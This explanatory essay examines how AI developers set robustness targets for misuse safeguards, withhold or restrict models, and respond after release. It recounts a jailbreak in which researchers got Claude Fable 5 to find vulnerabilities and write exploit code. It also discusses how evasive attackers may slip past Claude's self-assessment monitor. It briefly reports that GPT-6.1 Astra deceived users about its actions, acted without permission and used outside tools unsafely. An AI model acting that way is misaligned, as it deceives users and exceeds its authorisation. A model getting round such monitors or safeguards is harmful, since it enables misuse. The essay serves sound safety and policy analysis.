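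Under the terms reported so far, no evaluator can stop a release. METR can warn the public, and a company might delay a model to avoid a damaging review, but Anthropic makes the final decision. A warning would be much more persuasive if the evaluator had the preliminary safety case before testing began, because the evaluator could then announce, before the release, that the safeguards had missed the company's own target.

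## Withholding a model until its safeguards pass

Suppose the biology model's safeguards hold for 150 hours when the target is 184. The developer can't release the model as planned but has several options short of cancelling it.

The obvious response to a failed test is to delay the release, strengthen the safeguards and test them again. The developer then has to guard against passing by luck. If slightly inadequate safeguards have a 5% chance of passing each test, and the developer makes only trivial changes between tests, the chance of at least one pass is 23% in five tests (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40% in ten. Anyone judging the release therefore needs the results of every test, including the failures.

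The developer could also release the model to fewer users. With safeguards that hold for 150 hours, about 2.4% of attackers get through if they persist for 40 hours on average. The added risk stays within one incident in 100 years as long as no more than 21 people a year attack the model, instead of 50:

*A ≤ 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.0235) ≈ 21*

If vetting kept out 29 of the 50, and the other 21 were no more persistent than average, the existing safeguards would be strong enough for this smaller release.

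Another option is to disable the dangerous capability, for example by blocking all questions about viruses or sending them to a weaker model. Legitimate users then can't use the full model for that subject either. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that particular mistake.

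If none of this works, the developer can cancel the release. It may still be able to build a later product on the same base model, which is the result of the first stage of training.

### Lowering the target instead

All these options leave the tolerated risk unchanged. A developer that instead lowers the target either accepts more risk or changes its calculation so that the same safeguards pass. In the example, it could raise the tolerated rate from one added incident in 100 years to one in 42 years, so that 150 hours would be enough. It could also count an attack as successful only if it gets all 50 answers.

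A company that delays a model over its safeguards may release it six weeks later because its engineers rebuilt a classifier or because its managers agreed on a looser standard. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a record of what changed.

| Decision | What changes | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen and retest | The safeguards | The original target, every test result, and a list of repairs |
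| Release to fewer users | The number and type of attackers | The same tolerated risk, a recalculated target, and evidence that vetting works |
| Disable a capability | What the product can do | Tests showing that the capability stays off, and the rise in refusals |
| Cancel | The product | The failed result, and any plans to reuse the base model |
| Lower the target | The tolerated risk, an assumption or the definition of success | Both versions with their dates, the reason for the change, and the result under each |

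Before engineers begin repairs, the developer should also write down what would end the hold. Otherwise it can end the hold whenever the delay becomes too expensive and call the safeguards good enough. Most of this record can stay confidential if an outside reviewer keeps a dated copy.

### Anthropic's release hold of November 2026

The closest real case to Google's original release condition comes from Anthropic. On 30 November, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for new laws (Amodei, 2026). In it, Amodei reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained, in the passage that Johnson quotes, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

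Anthropic had a standard for its safeguards, found that they fell short, and withheld the models until the safeguards improved. These are the main parts of a release condition. The standard also rightly rises as models become more capable.

But the announcement doesn't show that Anthropic set the standard before testing the classifiers. Amodei didn't give a measure of their resistance or a level they had to reach, and he didn't name the delayed models.

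Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until January, a wait of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so there is no finished model yet whose safeguards could pass or fail. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

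Johnson's article treats the training delay and the release hold as one and says the release hold lasts six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* report them separately. The training delay will be reviewed in January, but Amodei tied the release hold to the quality of the classifiers, so it could end sooner or much later.

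According to the essay, Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A hold on general release doesn't by itself require such limits, since employees can keep using a model that customers can't.

Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blog also points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Either the release hold began after that or it doesn't cover updates like these.

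The training delay is better supported than the release hold, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated reason in the prospectus was protection against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The only public evidence for the release hold is Amodei's account, although the evaluators working inside Anthropic may be able to check it.

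### Earlier holds

Developers withheld models before they had robustness targets. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages that May and published the full model in November, after the feared harms had not appeared. Similar models from other developers had probably also made the restriction less useful. OpenAI had no test for GPT-2 to pass and ended the hold because its estimate of the danger had changed.

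Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that its first partners could repair vulnerabilities before models of similar ability reached the public, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Anthropic ended the hold in June by releasing Fable 5 with very strict filters, but it had not published how many repairs would be enough. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that keeping Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead.

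OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra after testing its capabilities, not because its safeguards had failed a test. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating. OpenAI therefore combined three of the options above: delay, stronger safeguards and restricted access. It had not said in advance how resistant the safeguards had to be.

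GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved later that month, had a different problem. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

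GPT-6.1 Astra did things that users hadn't asked for, which better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train the same base model further for future versions of GPT-6. In November, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards would take more time.

| Model | Reason for the hold | What the developer held back | What ended the hold |
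|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Possible use for fake news | The largest version | No sign of the feared harms after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities | General release | A public version with strict filters |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Release and some internal work | Stronger safeguards and a restricted public version |
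| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Deception and acting without permission | The whole release | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| New Anthropic models (November 2026) | Misuse classifiers below the desired standard | General release | Still in force at the start of December |

### Why competition makes voluntary holds unstable

A company that withholds a model bears the full cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. As an example with invented numbers shows, this can lead companies to release their models even when they would all prefer that everyone waited. Suppose two companies each have a model that has missed its target. Releasing it would earn a company $3 billion, but every release would cost each company $2 billion through lawsuits, public anger and harsher rules. The table shows one company's net result in each case.

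| | The other company holds | The other company releases |
|---|---|---|
| **This company holds** | 0 | −$2 billion |
| **This company releases** | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |

Each company is $1 billion better off releasing its model, whatever the other does, so both release and each loses $1 billion. If both had withheld their models, neither would have lost anything.

A rival's launch can quickly put pressure on a company that wants everyone to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, though this doesn't show that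 the model missed any safety standard.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Competition led it to drop that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

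Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said the careful developer would also fall behind in safety research, which depends on access to the most capable models. Anthropic added that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. In the new policy, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

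Like the marginal-risk argument, this reasoning would justify almost any release by a company that isn't far ahead, and most companies aren't.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can alter at any time. It lets senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto major advances in capability, but leaves that decision to their judgment. He also repeats another critic's point that a company that doesn't trust its own tests to trigger a pause has a wider problem, since it relies on the same tests to judge its models safe.

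Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed models they could have sold, which shows that companies can withhold models despite competition. Anthropic did so after removing its general promise to pause. In his November essay, Amodei argues that careful companies can even gain from competition. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice.

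These cases are weaker evidence about what would happen under greater pressure. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's lead was clear enough for it to wait as well. He suggested that it release no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another developer caught up. A conditional hold like this reduces what a developer loses by waiting, but a single rival can end it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

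Companies can also withhold models only as long as they trust each other to do the same. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and still not achieve its wider safety aims. The report proposes instead that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with effective checks that they have done so. Without such checks, each laboratory would have to trust its rivals' statements that their unreleased models are on hold.

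Competition from Chinese developers may be a weaker reason to avoid release delays than companies assume. Chinese developers can learn from new American models by using them and by copying methods that have already worked, so if American companies held their models for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. It concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American lead. This doesn't help an American company whose main rival is also American and only weeks behind.

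A binding rule would make it unprofitable to release a model before its safeguards pass. In the two-company example, a fine of more than $1 billion for releasing a model that missed its target would make withholding it the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

### What the law can require now

The EU comes closest to having such a rule. Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any serious risks to the public. They don't need approval before release, but Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it could exceed the $1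 billion in the example for any company with a turnover above about $33 billion.

The Act comes with a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is closer to a robustness target. Signatories decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable, and agree to release a model only if they find that its risks meet those criteria. Their safeguards also have to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. But each company writes its own criteria, and it sends the EU's AI Office a report rather than asking for permission.

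American state laws give authorities less power. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but can't block a release. In the two-company example, that penalty would be a thousandth of what a company gains by releasing early.

SB-53 does make a company's published promises enforceable. If a developer wrote the 184-hour target into its framework and released the model at 150 hours, the state could show that the developer had broken its own rule. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to enforce, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB-53 alongside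 its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will give the state one document and use another to make their real decisions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks, incident reports and fines. The legislature originally passed a version that would have prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that prohibition from the final law.

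The US federal government has no law designed to block unsafe models, but it has found other ways to block them. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

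These interventions show that the government can stop a release, but they don't give developers a standard to meet. By October, the administration had a framework for handling AI models, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration hadn't published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A developer can't design its safeguards to pass a test it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials lifted a restriction because the safeguards had improved.

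Critics of this informal power disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create clear requirements for frontier models and let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, within firm limits. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) worries more about the government's existing power to punish AI companies, which he argues has few clear limits and threatens expression that the US Constitution protects.

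Congress would probably have to act before any agency could run a full licensing system, according to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), which examines the powers the government could use in the meantime. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. An agency that refused a licence would also have to satisfy the ordinary legal requirements for administrative decisions. A refusal based on a measured failure to meet a published target would probably be easier to defend in court than one based on an official's general sense that the model was too dangerous.

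### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

In his November essay, Amodei proposes giving regulators explicit power to block a model's commercial release, and also its training or use inside the company, if compulsory tests find an unacceptable risk. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out the tests. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would not rely on voluntary agreements because a single company abandoning its promises is enough to put the public at risk.

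Part of the proposal resembles an industry-wide robustness target. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but preferred to make progress depend on safeguards because that would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. A company that wanted to release its model sooner would have to speed up its work on safeguards such as classifiers.

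Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, even if they had followed the new rules. This liability would give a developer a reason to go beyond the legal target when it knew of a weakness the official tests had missed.

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Neither proposal was law at the start of December.

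David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed cost of audits and tests, while businesses that make many small, specialised models can't. Legislators could address much of this objection by applying the rules only to models above a capability threshold, as Google does in its own framework. But some small models may cross that threshold, and a downloadable one could do serious harm.

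Others distrust the source of the proposal or think it too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by supporting regulation, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under their approach, a developer couldn't release such a model even if it improved the model's safeguards against misuse.

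Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments and testing but doubts they would have much effect. Companies already test their models, and one that wanted to get around the rules could write a report that looked complete but revealed little. Someone would still have to decide what the report must contain and when it was good enough.

A regulator with the power to block "unacceptable" risks would still be relying on the undefined word that Google uses now. Legislators could make the rule firmer by requiring each developer to file its target and test plan before testing begins. The regulator could reject a target that was too low, and a model that missed an approved target would stay off the market until it passed. A developer that then wanted a lower target would have to apply for one and give its reasons.

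## When safeguards weaken after release

Safeguards that meet a 184-hour target at release may miss it a few months later, even if the developer changes nothing. One reason is that attackers' tools improve. If new software halves the time evasion takes, to 92 hours, the share of attackers who persist long enough rises from 1% to 10% in the running example (e^(−92/40) ≈ 0.10), and the expected number of incidents rises tenfold. A popular product also attracts far more people looking for jailbreaks than any red team has members, and if one of them publishes a jailbreak, the rest can use it.

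The developer may also train the model further, which can make it more useful to attackers, or loosen a classifier because customers complain about refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 knowing that its biology classifiers would wrongly block many legitimate users, then changed the classifiers after release. After a change like this, the earlier red-team results come from tests of a system that customers no longer use.

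### Testing, forecasting and repair

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. If it can't repair the safeguards in that time, it restricts access.

After release, red-teamers can spend months on a single line of attack. They also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, and have a novice's budget to buy them. The developer also buys jailbreaks there if the price falls below what a novice might pay. A falling price is a warning sign that evasion is getting easier. The seller can sell the same method again, so the developer also has to train its safeguards to block it.

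The developer assumes that the safeguards stop working today and uses the uplift model to forecast the risk one month from now, so it doesn't have to predict when somebody will find a jailbreak. If the forecast risk is below the threshold, a developer that can respond within a month still has time. It has to act before the forecast crosses the threshold, even if the current risk is low.

Clymer and colleagues say the one-month limit is arbitrary and stands for a developer's cautious estimate of the time it needs to respond. The month starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer has about two months to notice it. They recommend that developers practise their response before release.

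### How repair time changes the target

A developer that repairs its safeguards slowly needs to start with a lower risk. In the running example, the developer tolerates 0.01 added incidents a year, and the model without safeguards would add one a year. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that immediately makes the safeguards useless, and the risk then rises gradually as novices finish their projects. The table uses invented figures for this rise.

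| Time from publication to repair | Rise in added incidents a year | Highest acceptable risk beforehand | Hours of evasion required at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 184 |
| 1 month | 0.001 | 0.009 | 188 |
| 2 months | 0.003 | 0.007 | 198 |
| 3 months | 0.008 | 0.002 | 249 |
| 4 months | 0.03 | None | No number is enough |

Safeguards that hold for 190 hours are therefore strong enough if the developer can repair them in one month, but not if the repair takes two. With a four-month repair time, the risk would exceed the limit even if no attacker could get through before the jailbreak appeared. The developer would then have to restrict access sooner or not release the model.

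The time in the table includes the weeks before the developer learns of the jailbreak. A developer that takes a month to notice a jailbreak and two months to fix it needs 249 hours of resistance, not 198. A target based on the usual repair time would also be too low for sophisticated jailbreaks, which Anthropic thought might take weeks or months to fix.

The example is also slightly too favourable to the developer. Repairing the safeguards stops attackers from getting more help, but they keep the answers they already have, and some could still finish their projects. For attacks that take only days, the developer would need safeguards that rarely fail completely, or a way to restrict access within hours.

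### What feeds the forecast

Bug bounties and repeat red-teaming show whether evasion is getting easier. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty can test safeguards continuously if the developer uses the same kinds of requests and the same grading as in the original evaluation. Otherwise, a rise in reports might only mean the developer has raised its rewards. A paid team that works a fixed number of hours each month gives a steadier comparison, although its members will also improve with practice.

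A developer learns more from incident reports about who is trying to misuse its model, and how often. In September 2026, Anthropic published its third report on misuse since March 2025. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes one case from the report, in which a user asked for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, although it could also have led to better vaccines. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company found the research less innocuous partly because it was to take place at a military research institute.

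A case like this could matter more to a forecast than another amateur's failed attempt, because a safety case built around lone novices doesn't cover a research institute with trained staff and a laboratory. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so nobody can use them to estimate how many attempts happen each year. Only one of them, which involved copying a model's abilities, concerned the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

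Monitoring can find attempts that nobody reports, but only where it is switched on, and it was off for the contractors' conversations that The Next Web described. Even a complete log doesn't directly show how many attackers there were. Anthropic's monitoring linked more than 100,000 incidents involving child sexual abuse to a single customer in August 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. A forecast that counted each incident as a separate person would greatly overestimate the number of attackers, so investigators have to group incidents by the people responsible.

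### Claude's self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic described the method behind that discovery, which it calls self-assessment. After Claude answers a user, a hidden instruction prompts it to judge whether the conversation involves harmful activity. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessment, which the user doesn't see, can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic has run the method since June on a large part of Claude's traffic, and it is available on every model since Fable 5.

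Self-assessment needs only about ten extra tokens because Claude has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo reports that it adds less than 2% to computing costs, compared with about 24% for an earlier safety system. The saving is smaller relative to the production-grade classifiers, which had already removed most of that cost. Self-assessment doesn't replace those classifiers, because it only flags conversations for later review and can't block a harmful answer.

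On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

The 78% measures agreement between two detectors. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the expensive classifier flags 500 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 390. If it flags none of the 500 the classifier missed, it catches 39% of all the misuse, and if it flags every one, it catches 89%. It would catch 78% of all the misuse only if it did equally well on both halves. The 94% has the same limitation.

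Self-assessment may well do worse on the conversations that the more compute-intensive classifier missed, because an attacker who disguises a harmful project well enough to get past one detector may get past the other too. Robustness targets concern users who deliberately try to evade safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially by these users.

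Anthropic has better evidence that self-assessment can detect unfamiliar types of misuse. Its researchers left some examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of them, according to Prothom Alo. But the researchers had already recognised those examples as harmful, so the result doesn't show how much misuse there is that nobody notices.

A developer could get a more useful figure by having red-teamers jailbreak the product through ordinary accounts and counting how many of their successful conversations the monitor flags. The developer would know that those conversations were harmful without relying on another classifier. The figure would still depend on how closely the red-teamers' methods resembled those of real attackers.

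False positives can also slow the response. In a million harmless conversations, a 1% false positive rate produces 10,000 false flags. At five minutes each, reviewers would need more than 830 hours to check them all. They can start with the high-priority flags, but the longer a serious case waits in the queue, the less time the developer has for repairs.

### Events that should reopen the safety case

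Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google may update its residual risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards after release based on monitoring, including information about incidents. If the change to a safety case is material, the governance function that approved the release has to review it. But Google doesn't define "material", set a deadline for the review or promise to restrict access during it.

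After each round of training that follows the initial stage, Google also checks for changes in capability to decide whether it has to repeat the full assessment. It looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run shorter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. But a training round could weaken the model's refusals without making it more capable, and benchmark scores wouldn't show that.

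The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessments, which could show that safeguards have gradually weakened even if no incident has occurred. A developer also needs to reassess between scheduled tests if something important changes. The next table applies both approaches to particular events.

| Event | Part of the safety case in doubt | Reason to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a jailbreak that works on many requests | The resistance measured before release | Google's monitoring rule and the institute's advice on new jailbreaks |
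| A new kind of attacker appears in incident reports | The assumptions about who attacks and for how long | Google's rule on incidents |
| A new version is more capable | The estimated uplift | Google's capability check |
| Engineers loosen a classifier | The match between the tested and released systems | The institute's advice to retest after significant changes |
| A competitor strengthens its safeguards | The claim that the release adds little risk | Google's use of other public models in judging risk |
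| A repair takes longer than planned | The forecast and the margin in the target | Clymer and colleagues' one-month limit |

Google also reviews the framework itself at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is seriously inadequate or that staff aren't following it. These reviews are much too slow to address a new jailbreak, but they could lead Google to correct a general weakness that several safety cases share.

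### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of its safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

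The order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the ban included Anthropic's foreign employees and that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone. With reliable identity checks, it might have been able to keep the models available to some customers.

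Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic also says that the jailbreak worked only on requests in its "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block anyway to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones. A jailbreak has to go further to elicit dangerous help when this margin is larger. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, which leads to more wrongful refusals.

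Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This result shows that Anthropic repaired a known weakness, but it doesn't measure resistance to other jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

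On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Geek cites a Politico report that Anthropic had agreed to improve its detection of risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity.

The response took less than the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but the government had restricted access before Anthropic and officials finished reviewing the evidence. Restricting access before the review is finished is easier to defend for cyberattacks, which can cause harm within days, than for a biological project that takes months. But if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, customers lost access because of help that attackers could already get elsewhere.

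The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should intervene. Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity rating with four criteria, much like those in the Frontier Model Forum's later draft. It also opened a bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity, but it didn't say how quickly it would finish a repair.
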